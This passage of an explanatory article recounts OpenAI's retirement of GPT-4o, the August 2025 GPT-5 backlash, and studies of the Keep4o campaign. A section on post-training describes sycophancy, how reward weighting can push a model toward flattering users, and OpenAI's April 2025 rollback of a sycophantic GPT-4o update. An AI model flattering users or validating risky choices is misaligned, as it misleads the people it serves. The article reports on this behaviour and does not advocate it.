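# The user campaign to keep GPT-4o and its effect on later ChatGPT models

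## What was GPT-4o, and how does a company change the model behind a chatbot?

GPT-4o is a large language model that OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released on 13 May 2024. For nearly fifteen months it was the model most people used in ChatGPT. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, and enough users objected that the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, despite a larger protest. The campaign to restore or preserve the model is called Keep4o, after its hashtag on the social network X, and was still active in October 2026.

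The "o" stands for "omni". Before GPT-4o, ChatGPT handled speech with a chain of three models: one turned speech into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and the third turned the reply into speech. The middle model received only a transcript, without tone of voice or background noise, and it could not laugh or sing. OpenAI trained GPT-4o as a single neural network on text, images and sound. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), it replied to speech in 320 milliseconds on average, compared with 5.4 seconds for the GPT-4 chain. OpenAI only demonstrated much of this on launch day, when the public could send text and images but got only text back. In typed English, GPT-4o was about as capable as its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo. The bigger change for ordinary users was that OpenAI put GPT-4o in the free version of ChatGPT, and gave Plus subscribers up to five times as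 many messages.

GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for an unusually long time. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, counted 641 days between its release and its retirement from ChatGPT. It was the default model for 451 of them. Leaving aside the original ChatGPT model, no other default had lasted as long when Wu wrote in August 2026. The 641 days include the few days in August 2025 when even Plus subscribers could not use GPT-4o.

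### One name, several models

OpenAI chooses which models appear in ChatGPT and adds features such as memory of earlier conversations. It also sells access to its models through an API, a paid interface that lets developers' software send text to a model and receive a reply. Developers name the model they want in each request and pay by the token, a fragment of text somewhat shorter than an average English word. OpenAI's *GPT-4o*, the model's entry in the developer documentation, lists a price of $2.50 per million tokens sent and $10 per million tokens received. A model removed from ChatGPT can therefore stay on sale in the API, and people with some technical skill, or customers of another company's app, can still use it there without ChatGPT's other features.

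In ChatGPT, the default model answers unless the user picks another from a menu. GPT-4o went from being the default to being one of the other models on the menu. Thurrott's *ChatGPT’s Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls* reported that when GPT-4o came back in August 2025, Plus subscribers at first had to switch on a setting called "show legacy models" to find it. By 13 August it was in the ordinary menu for everyone who paid, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). GPT-5 remained the default.

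The name "GPT-4o" also covered more than one model. In the API, OpenAI offers snapshots, which are dated versions that do not change, so that developers' software keeps behaving the same way. GPT-4o has had three, dated 13 May, 6 August and 20 November 2024. In ChatGPT, OpenAI updated the model under the same name. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record updates to GPT-4o in August, September and November 2024 and in January, March and April 2025. The January update moved the end of the model's training data from November 2023 to June 2024 and made it use emoji more freely. The March update reduced the emoji and, according to early testers, made the model better at understanding what users meant but had not spelled out. When OpenAI announced the August 2024 update, it wrote that users tended to prefer the new version, but admitted that it could not tell them exactly how the responses differed.

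Developers could also use this changing version, under the name chatgpt-4o-latest. OpenAI's documentation entry, *ChatGPT-4o*, describes it as the "GPT-4o model used in ChatGPT". In March 2025 OpenAI said it planned to bring that month's improvements to a fixed version with a date in its name within weeks. Wu found that it never did, and that the November 2024 snapshot is still the newest fixed version. OpenAI shut down chatgpt-4o-latest on 17 February 2026, four days after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. Since then, nobody has been able to buy access to the exact GPT-4o of summer 2025, and people who ask for "4o" back may have different versions in mind.

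OpenAI still works this way. In a *Changelog* entry of 24 November 2026, it announced another update to chat-latest, a name that points to whichever model ChatGPT's paying users currently have.

### What retirement means

A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Storing the weights is cheap, but it is expensive to keep them loaded on costly chips, ready to answer millions of people. When a company retires a model, it stops keeping the weights loaded but can still store them.

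OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT but change nothing in the API for the time being. The removal from ChatGPT was gradual. According to OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers kept GPT-4o until 3 April 2026 inside Custom GPTs, which are chatbots that customers configure for a particular job. Old conversations stayed in users' accounts, but a newer model generated any further replies. ChatGPT's voice and image features did not change, because they run on separate models built on a base similar to GPT-4o's.

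The API versions have their own end dates. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of models due for removal, gives 23 October 2026 for the May 2024 launch snapshot. A later edition gives 14 January 2027 for the two remaining snapshots, with notice dated 14 October 2026. That is three months' notice, but OpenAI promises in the same document to give at least six months for generally available models unless a safety or compliance concern requires a faster timetable.

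Even shutting down a model in the API does not delete it. OpenAI defines a shutdown as the point when a model stops accepting requests through the standard API, and says some developers may be able to keep using the model by arranging dedicated computing capacity. OpenAI keeps the weights and decides who may use them.

Open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights, however, never really retire, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model*, because anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep running it. OpenAI published the weights of two models, called gpt-oss, on 5 August 2025, two days before it released GPT-5. It has not published GPT-4o's weights, and by October 2026 some campaigners were asking it to, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026).

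### How a company changes a model's manner

The quickest way to change how a chatbot behaves is to rewrite its system prompt, the written instructions placed ahead of the user's conversation. This requires no training, and OpenAI can do it overnight for ChatGPT's models. In January 2026, the company rewrote the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant, a successor to GPT-4o, to make its default personality more conversational.

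Deeper changes come from training. A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The pre-trained model can continue almost any document but has no consistent way of responding to a person who asks it something. Post-training gives it one, and accounts for much of what users describe as a model's personality. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company post-trained GPT-4o.

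People or existing models first write responses that OpenAI considers ideal, and the new model trains on them until it produces similar ones. OpenAI then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, OpenAI's system scores each one, and the training process adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. These scores, called reward signals, can reflect whether a response is correct, helpful or safe, whether it fits the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it.

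The relative weight of the training signals matters as much as the signals themselves. In an invented example with only two signals, accuracy and user approval, each scored out of ten, a blunt, careful answer gets 9 for accuracy and 5 for approval, while a flattering, less careful one gets 6 and 9. If accuracy makes up 80% of the total, the careful answer scores higher, 8.2 to 6.6. If accuracy makes up only 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.8 to 6.6, and training will push the model towards answers of that kind. This can happen even if nobody at the company wanted a flattering model. Real post-training is far more complicated, but OpenAI likewise says that the set of signals and their relative weighting shape the model's final behaviour.

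To update GPT-4o, OpenAI usually tested many small adjustments separately and then combined them into one candidate model. The candidate went through automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, safety tests, and what staff call "vibe checks", in which experienced colleagues talk to the model and judge how it comes across. Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users while the rest kept the old one. It compared the two groups by how often people clicked thumbs up or thumbs down, which of two responses they preferred when shown both side by side, and how they used the product.

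So a company can use users' reactions twice, first as a reward signal to train the model and then as evidence on whether to release it. Both uses combine many users' reactions, so no single vote decides the outcome. Most people who click a thumb are probably thinking about the answer in front of them rather than the next version of the model. An A/B test is also limited to what the company has chosen to measure. For example, if a user gives a thumbs-up to an answer that later leads to a bad decision, a count of thumbs still records it as a success.

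That weakness matters most for sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them. If a user writes that he will resign tomorrow and put all his savings into a business that has no customers yet, a sycophantic reply would praise his courage and encourage him to trust his instincts. A better reply could be just as friendly, but it would include questions about how many months the savings will last and whether he could find a first customer before he resigns. Besides flattery, OpenAI counts validating a user's doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions as sycophancy. The company withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, days after releasing it, because of this sort of behaviour.

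### What GPT-5 changed in the product

By the summer of 2025, paying ChatGPT users had to work out which model to use from a long menu with names such as GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini-high. OpenAI meant GPT-5 to end this. The *GPT-5 system card*, the technical summary released with it, describes a single system with a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picks between them for each message. The router chooses based on the type and difficulty of the conversation, whether the task needs tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI continues to train the router using data on when people switch models by hand, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. The system card names the fast model, gpt-5-main, as the successor to GPT-4o.

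OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) told users that they no longer needed to choose the "right" model for a task. This was convenient for people who had no favourite, but most users lost the old menu at the same time. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quoted release notes that listed eight models for retirement at the launch, including GPT-4o, and was surprised that they were removed immediately, without a notice period. When users returned to an existing GPT-4o conversation, it opened in GPT-5. Plus subscribers still had a menu, but it offered only versions of GPT-5.

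From September 2025, even subscribers who had GPT-4o back could select it and still get some replies from other models. OpenAI had begun using the router to send sensitive or emotional parts of conversations to those models. Wu notes that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that this could happen in the middle of a chat, whichever model the user had selected.

### Dates

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
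| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| 25 April 2025 | OpenAI completes the rollout of a sycophantic update to GPT-4o; the rollback begins on 28 April |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes the default model and GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT |
| 9–13 August 2025 | GPT-4o returns to ChatGPT for paying subscribers |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces the retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
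| 23 October 2026 | API shutdown date for the launch snapshot of GPT-4o |
| 14 January 2027 | API shutdown date for the two remaining GPT-4o snapshots |

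## What happened in August 2025, and why did OpenAI reverse itself?

OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a livestream on 7 August 2025. About 700 million people were using ChatGPT every week, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that they would love GPT-5 much more than any earlier AI. A presenter told viewers that OpenAI was phasing out all its previous models, including GPT-4o. To demonstrate GPT-5's writing, the presenter asked both GPT-4o and GPT-5 for a eulogy to the earlier ChatGPT models, according to the machine transcript in Coconote's *GPT-5 Launch Summary*. The presenter read out a line from GPT-4o's eulogy, called it generic, and praised GPT-5's version as more genuine.

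OpenAI began moving accounts to GPT-5 the same day, and users lost the older models as soon as their accounts switched. Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, could still choose GPT-4o, as 9to5Mac (2025) reported. Enterprise customers had another week, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is pulling older ChatGPT models following GPT-5 launch*, and developers kept the older models in the API. The sudden loss affected free users and subscribers to the cheaper plans, especially Plus, which cost $20 a month.

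The router, which Altman called the "autoswitcher", also failed for part of Thursday during the launch. He later admitted that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

Within hours, thousands of users had posted petitions, testimonials and complaints (Lai, 2026, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*). A Reddit post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* received 10,000 upvotes. Its writer credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression, accused OpenAI of a bait-and-switch, and wrote "I'm done".

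### The promise on Reddit

On Friday 8 August, Altman and members of the GPT-5 team answered questions on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. Requests for GPT-4o came up more than anything else. One user wrote that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Altman called this an evocative image and replied that OpenAI was working on something, according to TechRadar's *'We hear you'*. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported that other subscribers said they had cancelled. Altman maintained that OpenAI had built GPT-5 to be better than the older models in every way, and many people in the thread disagreed.

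Shortly before noon Pacific time, about a day after the GPT-5 launch, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. He said the company would watch how much they used it to decide how long to support it.

Altman repeated the promise on X, alongside a list of fixes to GPT-5. In a second post that day, he wrote that OpenAI had "for sure underestimated" how much some of the things people liked in GPT-4o mattered to them, even if GPT-5 performed better in most ways. IBNS's *Sam Altman addresses GPT-5 backlash* (2025) reported that he also said users had very different opinions about the two models, so OpenAI needed to offer more ways to customise ChatGPT. In the meantime, it would finish the rollout and make GPT-5 warmer. He also warned that the company faced a "severe capacity challenge" the following week.

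Plus subscribers had GPT-4o back by the weekend, through the legacy-models setting, and on Tuesday 12 August OpenAI returned it to the ordinary menu.

Altman's other statements that month were apologetic about how OpenAI had removed the model, but more guarded about people's attachment to it. In a post on X, he called it a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people "depended on in their workflows", according to Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy*. He also wrote that attachment to particular AI models was different from, and stronger than, attachment to earlier technologies. According to The Stack, he was uneasy about people relying on ChatGPT for important decisions, and worried about subtle cases in which it might reinforce a fragile user's delusions.

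On Thursday 14 August, Sam Altman and other executives had dinner with ten reporters in San Francisco. "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout," he said there, according to The Verge's report, excerpted in OODA Loop's *I talked to Sam Altman about the GPT-5 launch fiasco*. He added that OpenAI had learned what it meant to upgrade a product for hundreds of millions of people in one day. About an hour before the dinner, the company released a warmer version of GPT-5, which it announced in its release notes on 15 August.

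### The terms of the return

Altman's first promise covered only Plus subscribers. One user in Lai's collection of posts complained of being stuck without GPT-4o on a Team account, a plan for small businesses. On 12 August, OpenAI extended the offer to the Team, Enterprise and Edu plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. The headline's "default" refers only to GPT-4o's place in the menu, since GPT-5 still answered unless a user chose another model.

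Free users did not get GPT-4o back. They had used it without paying until 7 August, but now the cheapest way to reach it in ChatGPT in most countries was a $20 subscription. Windows Central objected that this left many vulnerable people without their companion. OpenAI also reserved the model menu for paid plans, so most of ChatGPT's users had to stay on GPT-5.

OpenAI did not promise to keep GPT-4o permanently, but on 12 August Altman wrote that users would get "plenty of notice" if the company ever removed it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in an interview with The Verge that OpenAI would want to tell people when and how a model would be retired, as it already did for developers and large organisations. Heath (2025) reported this commitment as a change of policy in *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*.

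Neither man gave a minimum number of days. When asked how long GPT-4o would stay, Turley said that OpenAI had no date in mind and that he would love to keep it if there was no major reason to remove it. He also wanted to find out whether people were attached to GPT-4o itself or to qualities, such as its warmth, that OpenAI could build into GPT-5. If it was the qualities, he said, there might be other solutions. That left OpenAI room to retire the model once it thought GPT-5 had those qualities. Platformer argued that AI companies should give at least several months' warning before retiring a model, unless the model posed a risk of catastrophic harm.

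### Which complaints did the reversal answer?

Users were angry about several things, and GPT-4o's return was the most visible of several concessions OpenAI made that week. Nothing else could have satisfied people attached to the model, but only those who could pay got it back. The change in manner that upset them was partly deliberate. In its launch post, OpenAI described GPT-5 as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o, with fewer unnecessary emojis, and acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction. The company therefore knew that some people might like the new manner less but, going by Altman's explanation, misjudged how much they would care.

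The reversal also helped people who had built their work around GPT-4o. One user Lai quotes ran a creative business with the model as a "partner" and called its removal without notice a huge blow. But GPT-4o was no substitute for subscribers who had relied on o3 or GPT-4.1. They had to wait until 12 August, when OpenAI added a setting that brought back o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 for paying users. GPT-4.5 stayed exclusive to the Pro plan because, Altman said, it needed so many GPUs, the specialised chips that run the models.

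Restoring GPT-4o did not address complaints about usage limits. At launch, Plus subscribers could send up to 100 messages every three hours to GPT-5 and 200 a week to GPT-5 Thinking, the slower reasoning model, as The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025) reported. Heavy users of the earlier reasoning models found 200 far too few. OpenAI doubled the limits for the weekend. TechRadar's *Sam Altman confirms ChatGPT Plus subscribers will have increased rate limit* reported that on Sunday 10 August Altman promised that the limits for every class of model would soon be higher than before GPT-5. His promise suggests that some limits had fallen at the launch. Two days later, OpenAI raised the GPT-5 Thinking limit for Plus subscribers to 3,000 messages a week, fifteen times the original allowance, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*.

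OpenAI also had to repair the faulty router. Altman said on 8 August that GPT-5 would seem smarter from that day. OpenAI was also adjusting the "decision boundary", which determines whether a question goes to the fast model or the reasoning model, and the changes applied to free users too. Anyone who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o on 7 August may have been judging a broken system, so the fault probably made the first reactions worse. It cannot explain all of them, because The Decoder found that users were still divided over the two models on 9 August, after the repair.

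Some users disliked the router even when it worked, because they could not see which model had answered. *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reported that some suspected OpenAI of deceiving them. Platformer reported that users felt ChatGPT was now sending all their questions to cheaper, weaker models. In response, OpenAI promised to show which model was answering, and on 12 August it let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" versions of GPT-5.

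OpenAI gave the least attention to complaints about shorter answers. Heath reported that some users found GPT-5's replies shorter and less helpful. Altman did not include length in his list of repairs, and OpenAI did not mention it in the following week's release notes. Subscribers who wanted fuller replies could go back to GPT-4o, while free users could only ask GPT-5 to write more.

### Why did OpenAI act so quickly?

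OpenAI reversed itself partly because the decision was easy to make and carry out. According to The Verge's report of the dinner, Altman himself decided to bring GPT-4o back. OpenAI had never stopped running the model for Pro subscribers and developers. To restore it for Plus subscribers, the company had to put it back on their menu and find enough computing power to serve more people.

Restoring GPT-4o was technically simple, but it used chips that OpenAI badly needed for GPT-5. Turley acknowledged a cost to serving old models, and Altman told the reporters at dinner that the company was "out of GPUs".

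*The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next* is Heath's full interview with Turley. Turley said OpenAI had removed the old models for simplicity, and "it definitely wasn't a cost thing". He said most people found it overwhelming to choose a model for each question. OpenAI had kept the older models for Pro subscribers because it expected enthusiasts to be on that plan, and had not realised how many were on cheaper ones. Usage had grown since the launch, he said, but such figures might not capture how the most committed users felt. When Heath asked why OpenAI would pay to run GPT-4o if the figures looked good, Turley replied that the company wanted to build for both the average user and the enthusiast. He thought that basing decisions on short-term metrics was a good way to ruin a product.

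Some evidence supports the claim about simplicity. Altman published figures on 10 August showing that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Willison took this as a sign that few people had ever used the old menu to switch from GPT-4o. But the router now chose reasoning models for users, so the figures do not show that people preferred the answers. They help explain why OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option and kept GPT-5 as the default.

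Worry about the company's reputation is a plausible motive, but no executive named it. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* called the episode the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history and described the dinner invitation as damage control. The timing also fits, because Altman made his promise on 8 August while answering angry users in public, when the company could have had little idea how many would leave.

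The evidence that OpenAI reversed itself to protect revenue is weaker than the talk of cancelled subscriptions suggests. OpenAI did not say how many people cancelled. Its executives said that ChatGPT was reaching a new high in users every day and that API traffic had doubled within 48 hours of the launch. Neither figure settles whether revenue was the reason, since developers had never lost GPT-4o and the number of daily users is a poor measure of how many people pay.

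Money, or at least the shortage of chips, better explains why OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for subscribers. By 12 August, Altman had set out the company's priorities for allocating computing power. Paying ChatGPT users came first and would get more total usage than before GPT-5. Existing commitments to API customers came second, and improvements for free users came third. The decision to limit GPT-4o to subscribers fits this order, but the link is an inference because Altman's list did not mention the model.

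Sympathy played some part in the reversal, though mostly for people whose routines OpenAI had disrupted. Altman thanked the Reddit users for their passion, but when a reporter asked whether he had felt any grief over GPT-4o himself, he answered, "I had not an ounce of that." He said that only a very small percentage of users had a relationship with a model. Futurism reported that he was also thinking of the hundreds of millions who had no such relationship but had got used to ChatGPT responding supportively.

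Turley was uncomfortable with the attachment itself. He said that when he read that ChatGPT was someone's only and best friend, it did not feel like something he had wanted to build. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" was more alarmed. In posts reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025), roon described receiving quite a few private messages asking for GPT-4o's return, many of them "clearly written by 4o".

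## Who campaigned, and what did they ask for?

Keep4o has never had a membership list, and nobody knows how many people took part. Researchers have mostly counted posts on X that carried the campaign's hashtag. Lai studied English posts from the first days of the campaign. Wu followed the hashtag in all languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and collected posts from 6,270 accounts, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. Many people who missed GPT-4o presumably never posted about it, or did so somewhere else, such as Reddit, so the number of accounts is a poor guide to how many people wanted the model back.

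### Losing a tool and losing a companion

Lai collected 1,482 posts by 381 accounts, written between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and applied any of ten labels that fit. About 27% of the posts expressed what Lai calls relational attachment, treating GPT-4o as something like a friend or partner. About 13% expressed instrumental dependency, or reliance on the model as a tool, especially for work, and 6.3% expressed both. More than half of the posts received no label.

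In one post, a user complained that "ChatGPT 4o and o3 were so much more creative than GPT-5." In another, a user who called GPT-4o Hugh wrote, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye." A more creative model could in principle satisfy the first user but not the second, who felt they had lost someone in particular.

Many complaints fell in between. Lai quotes one user who wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," as an example of people wanting control over their tools, but the word "who" suggests that this user was thinking of more than a tool.

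The 13% also overstates how many posts were about work, since only 55 posts (3.7%) were labelled as being about productivity and automating tasks. Most of the 13% came from a label called "personal relevance", which covers feeling respected, understood and more confident. People with practical complaints may have made them elsewhere. OpenAI later said it had restored GPT-4o because some Plus and Pro subscribers needed more time to move important uses, such as coming up with creative ideas, to other models, and because they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

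Lai's percentages are shares of posts, not of people. Ten accounts wrote 28% of the posts, and one account wrote 79 of them, while more than half of the accounts posted only once. The 27% figure is too high for the group as a whole if the most prolific users were unusually attached to GPT-4o, and too low if they mostly repeated slogans.

The share also seems to vary with language. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August, nearly all from X, and classified 78% of the Japanese posts but only 38% of the English ones as mainly about attachment. Naito attributes this difference to Japanese culture putting more weight on a person's ties to others. A sample of 150 posts, found through a few search terms, cannot test that explanation, but it does suggest that Lai's English-only collection missed many of the most attached users.

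Many active campaigners also reported a disability or health condition. Duchesne and Xu (2025) recruited 645 people for their *GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* in December 2025, through the hashtag and a Reddit forum for complaints about ChatGPT. Of the 549 respondents who were current or former GPT-4o users, 65% reported at least one condition, including mental health conditions. Respondents chose to take part, so the figure describes people already engaged with the issue. Duchesne and Xu, who belong to the campaign themselves, warn against applying it to ChatGPT users in general.

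### Did the loss of choice turn complaints into protest?

Lai also wanted to explain why individual disappointment became collective protest, and hypothesized that people began to claim rights when they felt OpenAI had taken a choice away from them. To test this, Lai searched the posts for two sets of words. The first was about lost choice and ranged from mild phrases such as "suddenly changed", through "can't choose", to coercive words such as "forced". The second was about rights and included "consent" and "democracy".

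Claims about rights appeared in 23 of the 83 posts with any language about lost choice (27.7%) and in 209 of the other 1,399 posts (14.9%). They were nearly twice as common in the first group (risk ratio 1.85, 95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.68). Chance would be an unlikely explanation for this difference if every post were independent. Lai found no clear link between lost choice and words of grief or friendship. This fits the idea that losing a choice led people towards a particular kind of protest, rather than making them more emotional in general.

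Posts about lost choice made claims about rights more often than other posts did, but the whole difference comes from 31 posts that used the most coercive words. Sixteen of these (51.6%) made such claims, compared with seven of the other 52 posts about lost choice (13.5%). That second rate is slightly below the rate for posts without language about lost choice.

The 51.6% is also very uncertain. With only 31 posts, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 68%. Even that range assumes that the posts are independent, but one account could have written several of them.

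When Lai checked the word search against human readers, it had found only about a tenth of the posts they judged to be about lost choice. Judging by the published figures, the readers found roughly 670 such posts, so the search left nearly 600 of them in the comparison group. The two sets of words are also close in meaning. Lai gives "removed without consent" as an example of coercive language and "consent" as an example of rights language, and someone angry enough to write one may well write the other. Lai treats the 51.6% as suggestive and does not claim that lost choice caused the protest.

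Campaigners were less careful with these numbers. In its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the movement claimed that rates of rights-based protest "skyrocket" from 14.9% to 51.6% when users lose their choice, and that a user whose agency is violated is twice as likely to join the resistance. Lai's data cannot show how likely users were to join, because they include only people who were already posting under the campaign's hashtag.

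### Eight months of reasons and claims

Wu's collection is much larger and shows what campaigners wanted after the initial shock. It contains 61,846 original posts in 38 languages, excluding replies, reposts and quotes. Posting peaked around the retirement in February 2026, higher than in August 2025.

About 57,400 of the posts had enough text to classify. Of these, 40% gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o and 48% made what Wu calls a claim, a specific demand or objection. A post could have more than one of each, so the percentages below add up to more than 100.

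| | Category | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasons** (% of posts giving a reason) | Trust and relational continuity | 36.7% |
| | Interaction style and response quality | 30.6% |
| | User rights and legitimacy | 29.3% |
| | Lack of equivalent alternatives | 28.2% |
| | Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| | Personalised support and shared history | 11.4% |
| **Claims** (% of posts making a claim) | Platform accountability | 46.3% |
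| | Restoring or keeping access | 42.1% |
| | Opposition to changes in the model's behaviour | 20.9% |
| | User autonomy | 19.8% |
| | Opposition to stigma | 12.9% |
| | Rights and welfare of people or AI | 12.2% |
| | Fair transition and replacement | 11.6% |
| | Long-term preservation and independent use | 3.5% |

The most common reason was trust and relational continuity, which covers emotional support and the wish to keep an established bond. Just over a third of the posts that gave a reason mentioned it. Practical and personal reasons often overlapped in these posts too. Of the posts that valued GPT-4o for personalised help or a history of working together, 63% also cited trust or the relationship.

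Users asked for platform accountability in more posts than they asked for GPT-4o itself. Wu uses "platform accountability" to mean calls for OpenAI to explain major changes, respond to users' concerns and take responsibility for its decisions. One reason is probably that paying subscribers could still use GPT-4o for about six of the eight months. But from September OpenAI was sending some of their messages to other models, and many subscribers were angry about how the company was running a model they still had.

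The small gap between accountability and access is too uncertain to support strong conclusions. Wu had GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, classify the posts according to written definitions. By August 2026 Wu had published checks only for the reasons, based on 200 posts labelled by five AI models and one human researcher. On average, any two of these labellers agreed on about 70% of the labels that either had given a post. Wu had not finished checking the claims or main topics.

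An earlier count suggests how much the results depend on the method. In May 2026, the #Keep4o Community (2026) published a "case file" addressed to OpenAI, with an AI-assisted analysis of 61,846 posts from the same eight months, apparently the same collection. A trusted relationship was again the most common reason, at 36%, but the figure for the failure of substitutes was only 18%, compared with 28% in Wu's paper. The two analyses may have used different rules, such as how many reasons to record for each post.

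These posts would not represent GPT-4o's users as a whole even if they were all classified correctly. People who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to use a hashtag that asked OpenAI to keep the older model. The average account in Wu's collection wrote almost ten posts, so committed campaigners have much more influence on the results than occasional ones. Wu also notes that people may not state their full motives in public. For example, someone who misses a companion might feel more comfortable writing about consumer rights.

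### Petitions, an ultimatum and a paid plan

The campaign's written demands varied in scope. A Change.org petition, *Let Users Choose*, asked OpenAI to bring GPT-4o back as an optional "legacy" model, and stressed that its signers did not want to stop the development of new models. Another, *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Users*, went further and called for permanent access for subscribers, describing the model as "a specific tool" for writers, developers, students and other professionals.

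A post titled *GPT4o* on OpenAI's forum complained that users had no "right to continuity". The poster had built an app that gave the model a lasting memory, and wanted a snapshot of the latest version in ChatGPT rather than the fixed versions from 2024.

By 10 February 2026, three days before the retirement, the campaign's tone was much harsher. In its press release, the #keep4o movement demanded that OpenAI restore access, publish GPT-4o's weights for text and apologise publicly. It wanted the apology to cover what campaigners saw as false promises about the model's future, the rerouting of conversations without consent, and staff mocking users. The campaigners threatened to cancel their subscriptions together on 13 February if OpenAI did not agree by the end of the previous day.

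The #Keep4o Community's case file of May 2026 was closer to a business proposal. The group asked OpenAI either to restore GPT-4o for paying users or to sell access as a "Legacy Tier", for an extra fee on top of the normal subscription. Customers would get a daily allowance of, for example, 50,000 or 200,000 tokens, and OpenAI would leave the model unchanged. The group argued that a frozen model needs no further training and that daily limits would keep computing costs under control. It did not estimate how many people would pay or what the model would cost to run.

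Campaigners cared more about keeping GPT-4o permanently than their posts suggest. When Duchesne and Xu asked 421 current GPT-4o users what would meet their long-term needs, 90% wanted a binding commitment to keep the model available and 67% wanted OpenAI to release it as open source. In Wu's data, people asked for long-term preservation or independent use in only 3.5% of posts with claims. The survey listed these options, while Wu counted only posts where people raised the idea themselves.

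### Why did so few talk about leaving?

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman described two basic responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave (exit), or they can complain and try to change it (voice). Alternatives and ways of moving to them were the main topic of only 2.3% of the posts Wu classified, even though other chatbots were easy to find. Lai also found few stories of people moving to another service.

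According to Lai, switching to another company's chatbot, even a better one, made little sense to people who believed that their companion could exist only in GPT-4o. One of them wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Leaving was also impractical for people who had built their work and study around ChatGPT and could not take the model with them. Their remaining option was to appeal to OpenAI, the only company that could give them what they wanted.

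Users of an earlier companion app, Soulmate, responded differently when it closed in September 2023. Al-Sibai's *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down* reported that they had only about a week's notice. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher, gathered written answers from 58 of them. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), summarising Banks's results, says that users often described the closure as a literal or metaphorical death and that many tried to recreate their companion on another platform. That is possible only for someone who thinks of a companion as a personality and a set of shared memories rather than as the model itself. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of five Reddit communities for AI companions, also found that users' experience of a loss depended partly on whether they saw the companion as separate from the technology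 running it.

Replika, another companion app, removed erotic role-play in February 2023 but kept running. About half of its users were in romantic relationships with their companions, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). The paper proposes that people's reactions to such a change depend on "identity continuity", meaning whether the companion still seems to have the same persona. Some users mourned companions they could still talk to, because they no longer recognised them. The paper covers only Replika, but its lead researcher, De Freitas, and colleagues later studied the GPT-5 launch as a second such case, according to *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026).

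Like Soulmate's users, GPT-4o's users lost their companion entirely, but OpenAI and ChatGPT carried on, as Replika had. This probably made protest more attractive, since Soulmate's closure had left no service to put pressure on. OpenAI still ran GPT-4o for developers, and after August 2025 campaigners knew that the company had already given way once.

The posts may also miss many users who left, because people who had happily moved to another chatbot had little reason to keep posting #keep4o. In Duchesne and Xu's survey, 90% of current GPT-4o users with a disability or condition had looked for another model, and about 95% of those who had looked had not found an adequate one. The survey also reached more than 120 people who had left ChatGPT. Of those who had used it mainly for accessibility support, 34% had found a suitable alternative, compared with 49% of the others.

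The mass cancellation planned for February 2026 combined exit and voice. Campaigners threatened to leave in the hope that they would not have to.

### "Addiction" and "delusion"

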